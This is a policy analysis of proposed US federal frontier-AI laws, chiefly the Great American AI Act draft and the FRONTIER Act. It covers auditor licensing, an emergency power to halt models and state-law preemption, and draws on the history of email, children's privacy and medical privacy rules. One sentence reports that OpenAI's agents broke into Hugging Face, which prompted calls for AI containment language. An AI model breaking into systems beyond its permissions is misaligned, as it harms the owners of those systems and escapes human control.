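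The draft's safety rules are in one part of the first of its four titles. Like the state laws they build on, they require published frontier frameworks, a report on each new model, and incident reports within 15 days. The draft also adds two provisions that no state law has.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already exists inside the Commerce Department, but it has no statute of its own. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees and pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale.

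The other is a licensing system for auditors. Within a year of enactment, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization, which would audit them every six months. Auditors could see unredacted records and would send their reports to the federal center, which could order an extra audit after an incident and revoke the license of an auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Nobody could sue a licensed auditor for losses caused by a model it had audited.

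Bullock, who calls this the best federal framework yet proposed, found two gaps in it. The draft allows fines for developers that refuse to hire an auditor or withhold records, but it does not clearly require them to fix the problems the auditor finds. The whistleblower section protects only people who report a violation of federal AI law, so an employee who warned the government about a dangerous but legal experiment would have no protection. Trahan's office has signaled that it might fix both gaps.

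The rest of the draft covers many other subjects:

- **Workforce.** Employers announcing mass layoffs would have to say when AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses. The Labor Department would publish yearly forecasts for at least 15 occupations that AI is likely to affect.
- **Education.** The National Science Foundation would fund AI teaching in schools and name up to eight community colleges and career schools as "Centers of AI Excellence".
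- **Cybersecurity.** The draft would renew a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats, and pay for security work on widely used open-source software.
- **Research.** It would create a national pool of computing and data for researchers, and order a study of liquid cooling in data centers.

There are also higher fines for fraud committed with AI, and a study of how the government pressures AI companies over content.

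Few members would vote against a study of liquid cooling, and the layoff notices gave Democrats something to show unions. But the extra subjects would have given more committee chairs a chance to delay the bill. The layoff rules would normally go to the Education and Workforce Committee, for example, and the fraud penalties to the Judiciary Committee.

### Who opposed the draft

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labor unions and consumer advocates joined them. The House Democrats' AI commission said the bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock finds this criticism odd because no other federal bill had gone nearly as far on frontier safety.

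The more concrete complaint was about preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the bill's bipartisanship and its attention to loss of control but thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The group's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that states had already done more on child safety and consumer protection.

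The sponsors saw the same clause as the reason to act. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, argued that fifty different state laws would slow American companies competing with China and do little for consumers. She also said the draft would still let states protect children.

The draft had a problem beyond the dispute over which state laws the clause would affect. It mainly benefited people worried about catastrophic risk, while groups working on children's safety, consumer protection and jobs would have borne some of the losses. The workforce title was meant to help with jobs, but the bill contained nothing on child safety. The bill therefore offered child-safety groups nothing and might have hurt them, and these groups are better organized and more popular in Congress than AI safety researchers. Bullock makes the same point about the politics of the bill.

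The sponsors also lacked power over the agenda. They were relatively junior members, and neither seemed to have the support of party leaders.

### Bullock's case for one-to-one preemption

For three years, the draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. It exempted laws that apply generally and laws on activities after a model's release. Some commentators thought it would displace only the three state frontier laws, but Bullock expects courts to read it more broadly.

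No existing preemption statute uses the phrase, so judges would have to compare it with similar wording. It is narrower than "relating to", the kind of wording in the SECURE Data Act, but seems broader than the wording in the federal spam law, which preempts only laws that expressly regulate commercial email.

Courts interpreting comparable clauses usually ask what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, which was formally a rule about sales. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because in practice it regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

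A state law that forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm could fail in the same way. As written, the law regulates a product that people already use. But if a company can comply only by changing how it trains the model, a judge might treat the law as regulating development. Bullock thinks Idaho's chatbot law might be at risk for this reason. Several other state laws would almost certainly fail, including parts of Texas's AI law, a California law on training data, and the lighter law replacing Colorado's AI Act.

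Bullock is more worried about laws that states have not yet written. As models become more dangerous, states may pass rules in 2027 or 2028 that would have had no chance in 2026, and the draft would block those rules. Passing laws is much harder for Congress than for states, so a framework written in 2026 might stay in place for years, regardless of what models could do by then. Bullock concludes that the draft, as written, would do more harm than good.

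The proposed remedy is for federal law to displace state law only on the subjects it covers. If Congress sets rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, states could no longer set their own rules on those three subjects but could still regulate others. Bullock predicts that most AI safety advocates would then support the bill or stay neutral, as would some other opponents, such as child-safety groups.

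One-to-one preemption gives companies less than broader preemption would. A firm that offers a chatbot nationwide would still face the patchwork of state rules on children, privacy and consumer protection that Houchin wanted to end. But one-to-one preemption does remove the state laws aimed specifically at the handful of frontier developers. Its opponents are also easier to identify in advance, because only people who care about state rules on the preempted subjects lose anything.

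### What the FRONTIER Act changed

Obernolte, Trahan and the draft's four other supporters introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited comments from researchers and advocates with turning the draft into "a targeted bill". The release describes the act as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework, so the sponsors may still want to pass the rest separately.

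The table compares the draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Frontier safety, workforce, education, cybersecurity, research | Frontier safety |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in a year | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
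| Licensed auditors | For all large developers | Only for "very large" ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | None | Commerce secretary, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Federal center | $100 million a year for three years | Not included |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
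| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" model development | Those on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk |
| End of preemption | After three years | No end date |

The bill covers fewer subjects, having dropped three of the four titles and several parts of the remaining one. It also leaves the federal center without the guaranteed funding and special pay rules, although a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write regulations and license the auditors.

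The bill's control over developers is in some ways broader. The new size test counts spending as well as revenue. A startup with $100 million in revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI would not have been "large" under the draft, but it would be under the bill. A company with $600 million in revenue and little AI spending would have been large under the draft but not under the bill. Large developers that do not qualify as very large would need only an annual audit, and the auditor would not need a federal license, much as in Illinois.

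The most important addition is the power to stop a model. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. It works in steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
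2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most, unless the secretary makes a formal written finding and replaces it with a final order.
4. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

Except for constitutional challenges, courts could review only a final order. A company that violated an order could pay up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised measures like the export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models in June, but only if officials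 gave catastrophic risk as their reason.

One of the two gaps Bullock identified has only partly closed. A very large developer would have 14 days to tell its auditor how it plans to respond to the recommendations, and the auditor would judge whether the plan is adequate. The bill does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. An auditor who sees an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the secretary within 72 hours, but the response to less urgent failures would depend on later regulations. The other gap, on whistleblowers, widened when the sponsors dropped that section.

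The preemption clause comes close to what Bullock proposed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that the clause limits preemption to the functions the Act takes over, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. States would keep their laws on child safety, the use of AI and their own purchases. State attorneys general who opted in could receive reports and sue developers under the federal law. This arrangement resembles the 1990 bargain on nutrition labels.

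The clause forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, but the bill does not define "new". A court might decide that existing laws stay in place, although the sponsors clearly meant to displace three of them. The list of covered subjects also omits any general duty to make a model safe, so a state might still be able to pass a duty of care like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, even though a milder law requiring a safety report would be void. Whistleblower protections like California's also seem to survive because the list omits them.

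The FRONTIER Act would preempt fewer state laws than the draft, but its preemption would last until Congress ended it, whereas the draft's would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Which clause is better for states depends on how much they would want to legislate on the three subjects after 2029. If they mostly want to legislate on children, jobs or safety standards, the FRONTIER Act would restrict them much less than the draft would have.

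The bill is therefore narrower than the earlier draft in the subjects it covers and the range of state laws it affects, but not in how much power the government would have over the largest developers or how long preemption would last.

### Why the narrower bill has not moved

Although the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) covers only one subject, the Speaker referred it to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

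In August one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, asked for a markup in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also wanted new language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in gave the bill the kind of triggering event that had helped earlier narrow laws. But on September 9 LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* still listed the bill as pending in Energy and Commerce, with no action since July. No federal frontier law had passed by early December.

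Much narrower bills have also stalled. In June the House Science Committee considered ten AI bills. According to the committee's Republicans, it approved two of them, a bill on voluntary guidelines for preparing federal data for AI and the AI Security and Innovation Act, each by 29 votes to 0. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* shows that Obernolte had written the committee's version of the second bill. But on September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor.

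These votes suggest that a bill can avoid every major dispute and still wait for floor time. A unanimous bill needs little of it, so the obstacle was more likely the leadership's priorities than a lack of support. The House made time that week for a bill on how much data centers pay for electricity. Voters notice their electricity costs, but few have an opinion about guidelines for federal data.

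### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Two terms of Anthropic's version differ sharply from the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would not need a license, so nobody in government would check their competence or independence before they started work. The government could block a model only after convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the secretary could act first and defend the order in court later. That difference could matter a great deal if a model were about to cause serious harm. Anthropic's version would better protect companies against an official who misused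 the power, which is a concern for a firm that the government had recently forced to withdraw two models.

The bill would also have overridden some state laws. After the leak, Anthropic said that the bill's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The company has not settled what the new clause will cover, so it is unclear whether the clause will resemble the FRONTIER Act's list of three subjects. Anthropic's response suggests that even a developer with a direct interest in a single national rule did not want to defend broad preemption in public.

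### What the November elections change

All of these bills lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first, and Democrats will control both chambers after that. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published by Lawfare, Smith (2026) expects the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

The biggest change is in who sets the agenda. Guthrie will lose the Energy and Commerce chair, which would normally pass to Frank Pallone, and Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee. Pallone has negotiated preemption clauses twice, in the ADPPA and the children's online safety package. Cantwell helped remove the moratorium, though she accepted broad preemption in the 2024 privacy bill in return for a right to sue. With Trahan in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, a new version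 of their bill would probably be stricter on developers or restrict the states less.

Democrats cannot pass such a bill alone, since they will need at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster and President Trump could veto the result. Since 2025, he has wanted Congress to block state AI laws, but many House Democrats rejected a proposed three-year block within hours. The two sides have limited room for agreement, but they are more likely to accept one-to-one preemption than the alternatives. The White House could say that it had secured a national standard, and Democrats could say that state laws on children and consumers had survived.

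Much will also depend on the Speaker. If Democrats choose their current leader, Hakeem Jeffries, the House will again have a Speaker whose state has its own law on the subject, in this case New York's RAISE Act.

### The AI bills and the ADPPA, stage by stage

| Stage | ADPPA | Great American AI Act and FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft | June 3, 2022 | June 4, 2026 |
| Lead authors | House committee's chair and senior Republican, and the senior Republican on the Senate committee | Two House members who led neither committee |
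| Introduction | June 21, 2022, with the same broad scope | July 23, 2026, cut to one subject |
| House committee | Approved 53 to 2 on July 20 | No vote by September 9 |
| House floor | Speaker refused a vote | No vote by mid-September |
| Senate | Committee chair opposed it | No bill received from the House |
| Preemption | Most state privacy laws, with sixteen categories of exception | Three subjects within frontier safety |
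| Private suits against companies | Limited | None |
| End | Lapsed in January 2023 | Lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |

The two drafts appeared almost exactly four years apart. The broader one, the ADPPA, was out of committee 47 days after its release, while the AI sponsors took 49 days just to introduce their bill. Narrowing the text took some of that time, but the sponsors' power to schedule a markup matters more. Pallone could schedule one for his own bill in 2022, whereas Obernolte and Trahan had to ask Guthrie. The AI bill has not yet faced the people who stopped the ADPPA, so its lack of progress is poor evidence of how a Speaker or the Senate would treat a narrow bill.

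Private lawsuits, which helped turn Cantwell against the ADPPA, have not been a major issue for the FRONTIER Act. None of the three state frontier laws lets the public sue developers, so advocates are not defending an existing right. But this also means the sponsors cannot offer a right to sue in exchange for preemption. Instead, they mainly offer the Act's licensed auditors and emergency power.

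State law is also a smaller obstacle to the AI bill than it was to the ADPPA, at least for now. California's privacy law was well established by 2022, whereas only one of the three frontier laws is in force. Starting in January, officials in two more states will be running programs that a federal bill would end.

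## What keeps a safety requirement in force

After enactment, a safety requirement can still start late, go unenforced, fall out of date or end when power changes hands. The email privacy law of 1986 is still in force with a long-outdated time limit, while the FTC has twice rewritten the children's privacy rules. Federal medical privacy rules exist only because Congress had directed the health department to write them if Congress did not pass its own privacy law in time. How well each law kept up depended largely on whether anyone could change its details without a new act of Congress.

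### What makes a reform last

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, follows six federal reforms after they became law, including airline deregulation, cuts to farm subsidies and the tax reform of 1986. In *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman (2008) describes them as made for the general public, without powerful interest groups behind them. Kelman helped lead one of the six, the 1990s overhaul of government purchasing. Rules on frontier AI are similar, since almost everyone would gain something from avoiding a disaster, while a few firms bear the cost.

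Such reforms are easy to undo because the disruption comes before the results. In *Reinventing Reform*, Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's program to streamline government, points out that reforms disrupt existing power arrangements at once, while their sponsors have often left office by the time the results appear.

Patashnik argues that lasting reforms change the politics around a policy and break up the old "policy subsystem", the committees, agencies and interests that ran the previous policy. Before 1978 a federal board controlled airlines' fares and routes. Congress deregulated the industry and then closed the board. Airlines rebuilt their networks for the new market, and some new carriers could not have existed under the old rules, so few people both wanted to bring the board back and had the power to do it. The 1996 farm reform reduced subsidies tied to crop prices but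 left the agriculture committees and farm lobbies in place. When prices fell, Congress voted emergency payments, and in 2002 it restored price-linked support.

Supporters can also emerge after a law passes. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident older people would mobilize to protect their new Medicare benefits. Medicare has lasted, but it did not lead to the broader coverage that some of its sponsors wanted. A narrow AI law may likewise not grow by itself.

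A law is easiest to change before it takes effect, because nobody has invested in it yet. At that stage, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems.

### The 180-day email rule

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 governs when officials can read stored email. They need a warrant for a message that a provider has held for 180 days or less. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* allows them to get older messages with a subpoena if they notify the customer, though they can sometimes delay the notice. A subpoena does not require a judge to find probable cause.

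The limit was reasonable in 1986. IAPP's *The Email Privacy Act* explains that storage was expensive, so people regularly cleared out their mailboxes, and the law treated messages older than 180 days as abandoned. Once storage became cheap, people kept their email for years, so the unchanged rule covered more and more messages that their owners still cared about.

Congress amended this section of the law through 14 acts between 1988 and 2018, and even realigned the margins of a paragraph in 2002, but none of the acts removed the 180-day limit.

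In April 2016 the House passed a bill to remove it, the Email Privacy Act, by 419 to 0, according to Fortune's *Email Privacy Bill Unanimously Passes U.S. House* (2016). In the Senate Judiciary Committee, members proposed amendments that would have expanded surveillance, including the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval. The bill's Republican sponsor, Mike Lee, took it off the committee's agenda so that it would not be used to pass that expansion. Narrow privacy rules have often become law as part of larger bills, but a popular narrow bill can also attract amendments that prevent it from passing.

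By 2024, a decade of attempts to reform the law had failed, according to McCutcheon (2024). Representatives Suzan DelBene and Warren Davidson introduced the latest reform bill in May 2026, with endorsements from groups as different as the US Chamber of Commerce and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Senator Ron Wyden says that only a federal appeals court decision now protects old emails from warrantless access (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, *Davidson Introduces Bill to Require Warrants to Access Americans' Emails*, 2026). That ruling, *United States v. Warshak* (2010), binds federal courts in four states. Pell and Salgado call the rules "frozen in time" and even less appropriate for AI (*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, 2026).

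The 180-day rule has therefore met every condition for a durable requirement except being kept up to date. It has stayed in force through six changes of party in the White House, but it now protects people less than it did when Congress wrote it.

A computing threshold could fail in the same way, since legislators use 10^26 operations as a proxy for "dangerous", much as Congress used 180 days for "abandoned". As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall outside the law without anyone voting to exempt them.

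### How the FTC kept children's privacy rules current

COPPA, the 1998 children's privacy law, set some details itself and left others to the FTC. The U.S. Code's *Children's Online Privacy Protection* (2022) defines a child as anyone under 13. It lists names, email addresses and telephone numbers as personal information, along with any other identifier that the FTC determines would let someone contact a specific person. Congress gave the FTC one year to write the rules.

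The FTC has used that power to cover technologies that barely existed in 1998. Its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2013) extended protection to location data and "persistent identifiers", such as cookies that recognize a user across websites. It also made operators of children's sites responsible for the plug-ins and advertising networks that collect data through those sites. A coloring game that lets an advertising network track a child across sites would now need a parent's consent.

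The FTC also relaxed a requirement that had become impractical. Sites that let children post messages could avoid the consent rules only if they first deleted all personal information, which no automated filter could guarantee. From 2013, they needed only to take reasonable measures to delete virtually all of it.

The next update, the Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), added biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints. Industry commenters argued that the FTC had no authority to add them because a fingerprint does not let anyone contact a child. The FTC replied that companies use such identifiers to unlock devices and accounts, and could use them to target particular children with advertisements. But it dropped wording on data "derived from" a child's voice, gait or face, partly because some of that data cannot currently identify anyone.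 It also shelved its proposals on school technology to avoid conflicting with rules that the Education Department planned to change.

Both updates were slow. The first took effect 39 months after the review opened. The second review opened in July 2019, and the main compliance deadline was 81 months later, in April 2026. Congress had required only one review, within five years of the first rules, so the FTC could have left the rules alone after that.

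The FTC cannot change COPPA's age limit because the statute sets it, so extending the protections to teenagers takes a new law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of COPPA 2.0* (2025) shows that the bill proposed to do this, COPPA 2.0, would also add biometric data to the statute. That addition would largely settle the argument over the FTC's authority.

### The default that produced medical privacy rules

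HIPAA gave Congress three years to pass a medical privacy statute. If Congress missed that deadline, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had six more months to issue its own rules.

In 1999, the Senate health committee tried several times to mark up a medical records privacy bill but could not resolve two key issues, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Medical Records Privacy Discussed at Senate Committee Hearing*. Congress missed its August 21 deadline that year. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then missed its own deadline, which the Congressional Research Service's *Summary of the Proposed Rule* gives as February 21, 2000. HHS issued the final rule that December, and most hospitals and insurers did not have to comply until April 2003.

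Deadlock in Congress usually helps opponents of a new rule, but here it brought the HHS rules closer, so opponents could not win simply by delaying a bill.

The default's weakness was that HHS had only the powers Congress gave it in 1996. HHS's *Proposed Standards for Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* explains that the rules could cover health plans, clearinghouses that process claims, and providers that transmit records electronically, but could not cover many of the organizations that receive records from them. HHS partly got around this by requiring hospitals and insurers to put privacy terms in their contracts with outside firms. It could not let patients sue, and fines could not exceed $25,000 a year for each standard violated. In 2009 Congress applied many of the rules directly to contractors and raised the annual cap to $1.5 million.

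George W. Bush became president less than four weeks after HHS published the rules. His administration reopened them for comment but let them take effect, and in 2002 it removed a requirement that patients consent before providers use their records for treatment and payment. By then the health industry was preparing to comply. Every covered organization had to appoint a privacy official, train its staff and set up a way to handle complaints. These investments fit Patashnik's account, since organizations that have already paid to comply have less reason to seek repeal.

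### What *Loper Bright* changed

For 40 years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

Congress can still give an agency discretion. According to a passage quoted by Yale Journal on Regulation, a statute can expressly let the agency define a term, let it "fill up the details", or use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that courts still review policy choices within such a delegation under a deferential standard. Disputes will therefore mostly be about whether Congress delegated a particular choice.

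HHS lost one of these disputes in June 2025. After the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, HHS had amended the HIPAA rules to stop hospitals and insurers from disclosing records to people investigating lawful abortions and other reproductive care. In *Purl v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2025), Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas struck down most of the changes. He cited *Loper Bright* and held that HHS had overstepped its authority, partly because HIPAA forbids limiting state public health laws.

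HHS's new leadership had also stopped defending the changes. On January 17, 2025, the Biden administration had asked the judge to rule for HHS, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Purl's HIPAA Ruling Rolls Back Essential Reproductive Privacy Protections Nationwide*. After President Trump took office, HHS told the court that it was reviewing the rule and would not address the merits. Constangy's *Texas federal court vacates most of HIPAA Reproductive Privacy Rule* reports that an appeals court dismissed an appeal in September 2025.

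To repeal a rule, an agency normally has to propose the change, take comments and justify the decision, which can take years. If someone has already sued over the rule, a new administration can get the same result much faster by not defending it.

For AI, this suggests that Congress should say exactly what officials may change. A statute could set the threshold at 10^26 operations and let the commerce secretary raise it, lower it or replace it with a better measure of dangerous capability. If the statute gave the secretary only a general power to carry out the law, a court might well rule that the secretary could not change the number. Bullock similarly doubts that judges would let regulators use general rulemaking to make developers fix the problems that auditors find.

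### Writing a threshold that can change

Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. After 39 months, the time the FTC's first update took, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with about a tenth of the computing, or 10^25 operations. After 81 months, the time the second update took, it would need about a hundredth, or 10^24. A rule that changes one number should be much quicker to write than a full revision of the children's privacy rules, but even a two-year delay would let a developer match the model with a quarter of the computing.

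The threshold can also come to cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models with over 10^26 operations, including models well behind the frontier. Officials therefore need the power to raise the threshold as well as lower it.

The main choice for drafters is what happens if nobody acts.

| Design | Example | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Number fixed in the statute | The 180-day email rule | The number stays |
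| Officials recommend changes, legislators decide | California's frontier law, from 2027 | The number stays |
| Agency may change the number | The FTC's power to add identifiers | The number stays |
| Agency must act if Congress does not | HIPAA's privacy deadline | The agency breaks the law, and someone can sue |
| Number adjusts each year unless the agency sets another | None of the laws above | The number changes |

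The last design changes the threshold automatically, so it does not rely on an agency to act on time. For example, the threshold could halve every January unless the commerce secretary published reasons for a different figure. Companies that thought the new number too low would have to make their case to the secretary. But an automatic formula may be hard to pass because developers could work out exactly when it would cover them, whereas HIPAA left the content of its privacy rules open. The formula could also be badly wrong if progress slowed, and would then cover small firms for no good reason.

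Regular review dates are easier to agree on but have less effect. COPPA mandated only one review, which shows that a review clause should require repeated reviews. California's annual review will help only if legislators follow the review's recommendations.

### Money, penalties and expiry dates

Officials can update a threshold only if they can tell that it is out of date, which takes people who can test models on both sides of it. The Great American AI Act draft authorized money for the federal center to do this work, but Congress must still provide it in annual spending bills, where a hostile majority can reduce it without amending the safety law. Fees from developers are harder to cut off this way, so the charges on large developers in New York and Illinois may help protect those states' programs.

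Penalties also go out of date. HIPAA's cap stayed at $25,000 for 13 years before Congress raised it. COPPA's maximum penalty, by contrast, rises with inflation every year. It was $53,088 per violation in 2025, and a company with many young users could face thousands of violations. The state frontier laws set their maximum fines in dollars, so a fine matters less to a developer as its revenue grows. The EU can instead charge a percentage of turnover. A small fine also weakens the threshold of 10^26 operations, because developers count their own operations and one close to the threshold would have little to lose by undercounting.

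A law with an expiry date can lapse even when it has broad support. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, had a ten-year sunset clause and lapsed when the government shut down on October 1, 2025. Congress revived it in November, but only until the end of January. Opponents of a safety law with an expiry date could end it by preventing a renewal vote. If drafters want a threshold to expire so that Congress has to reconsider it, they should add a replacement number that applies automatically, or the duties will no longer cover anyone.

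### Executive orders and export controls

Presidents can act much faster than Congress. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their plans and safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

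Two parts of Biden's policy survived. State legislators adopted the 10^26 threshold, and the Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This is roughly what Patashnik's theory would predict, because the duty to report had built up no supporters by January 2025, while the institute had staff, expertise and working relationships with AI companies.

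The Trump administration has since returned to oversight, again without a new statute. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary program led by the National Security Agency to test frontier models for offensive hacking abilities before release. Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Access returned on July 1, according to a Lawfare analysis published in October.

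The export controls showed that the government can stop a model within days. But Bullock argues that officials were caught by surprise and improvised, using powers that Congress had not designed for AI and that may not have been legal for this purpose. Anthropic had no formal chance to contest the decision beforehand, and other developers did not learn how to avoid the same treatment. By contrast, companies can decline to take part in the voluntary program.

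The law behind export controls is durable because Congress enacted it and any administration can use it. But it gives officials a power that a new commerce secretary could decide never to use on AI, and it does not require anyone to make AI models safer.

### Building federal capacity before it is needed

Citing the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, Bullock argues that even a modest federal law would be worthwhile because it would prepare the government for a stricter one. AI could create very serious national-security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the government may need to regulate heavily, and only the federal government has the resources and constitutional authority for work that complex. Officials cannot acquire the necessary skills in months, so Bullock thinks Congress should start building them now.

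By this argument, a law that mostly sets up reporting and auditor licensing has value even if its early requirements are weak. The FTC had enforced the children's privacy rules for a decade when it began its 2010 review, so it knew which parts were not working.

But Congress cannot make officials care about the work it assigns them. Bullock concedes that the Commerce Department might not make frontier safety a priority, since Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about it. Bullock responds that a later secretary could still use the law, as could Lutnick after a serious incident.

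This reply holds better for legal powers than for expertise. A power to write rules lasts indefinitely, but specialists with little to do will leave for AI companies, and the draft's funding would have ended after three years. An idle federal department does little harm if states keep their own laws, but if the federal law preempts those laws, there may be no one else to do the work.

Congress can reduce the risk by giving the department duties with deadlines, because courts can order an agency to do what a statute requires. Congress can also provide a second enforcer. Under COPPA, state attorneys general can sue companies that break the FTC's rules, unless the FTC is already suing the same company over the same violation. Attorneys general could likewise sue developers under the FRONTIER Act, but they could not license auditors or suspend a dangerous model, so the use of those powers would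 still depend on a willing commerce secretary.

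## Applying the privacy lesson to frontier AI, and the designs on offer

Deadlines, rulemaking powers and a second enforcer are useful only if Congress passes a law that contains them, and its record on privacy suggests it may not. But frontier AI differs from consumer data in several ways, some of which should make a federal law easier to pass.

### Where the comparison holds

Lawyers who followed the privacy debate often expect AI legislation to go the same way. In Tech Brew's *Will US AI regulation follow the same path as data privacy?*, Tyler Thompson of the law firm Reed Smith said it could, adding that many people "just don't want that". The central dispute is the same. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* describes Congress as again choosing between a federal floor that states can build on and a ceiling they cannot exceed.

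States moved first on both privacy and AI. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws directly related to AI, according to a New York University count that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite. The two efforts also share a House committee. Energy and Commerce approved the ADPPA, and four of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors sit on it, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). Frank Pallone and Maria Cantwell, the likely House and Senate committee chairs from January, both negotiated privacy bills.

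Companies have also behaved similarly on privacy and AI. In 2022, advertisers who had spent years asking for a federal privacy law opposed the ADPPA's limits on data use, and tech firms opposed its right to sue, as *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* recounts. In 2025, supporters of the AI moratorium offered no federal rules in exchange for ten years without state ones. The essay infers that the industry prefers the patchwork to the concessions needed to end it, and notes that venture investment in American AI startups rose 85 percent in 2025, to $211 billion. The investment figure is weak evidence, since no state frontier law was in force that year, but the record of refused compromises is more persuasive.

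The failure of the privacy bills has become an argument against AI preemption. When Marsha Blackburn moved to strike the moratorium, she said Congress had proved that it could not "legislate on emerging technology", according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. She wanted Congress to pass a federal privacy framework and the Kids Online Safety Act before it blocked any state laws.

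Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, thinks comparing the AI proposals to the privacy bills makes the proposals look better than they are. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*, Butler (2025) points out that both parties took part in the privacy talks, and that the negotiators wanted a federal standard that would leave states free to act outside its scope. The moratorium's supporters wanted to block the states first and write the standard later. That was a fair criticism in December 2025, but the FRONTIER Act follows the privacy pattern much more closely than the moratorium did.

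### Where frontier AI differs

The most obvious difference between privacy and frontier AI is the number of firms a law would cover. Almost every business holds personal data, whereas the Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that five to ten American companies build frontier systems. A frontier law therefore needs only one regulator and creates few direct opponents. But those opponents are rich and well organized, and a handful of companies can comply with three similar state laws without much trouble. The small number of firms makes a law much easier to write and enforce, but only somewhat easier to pass.

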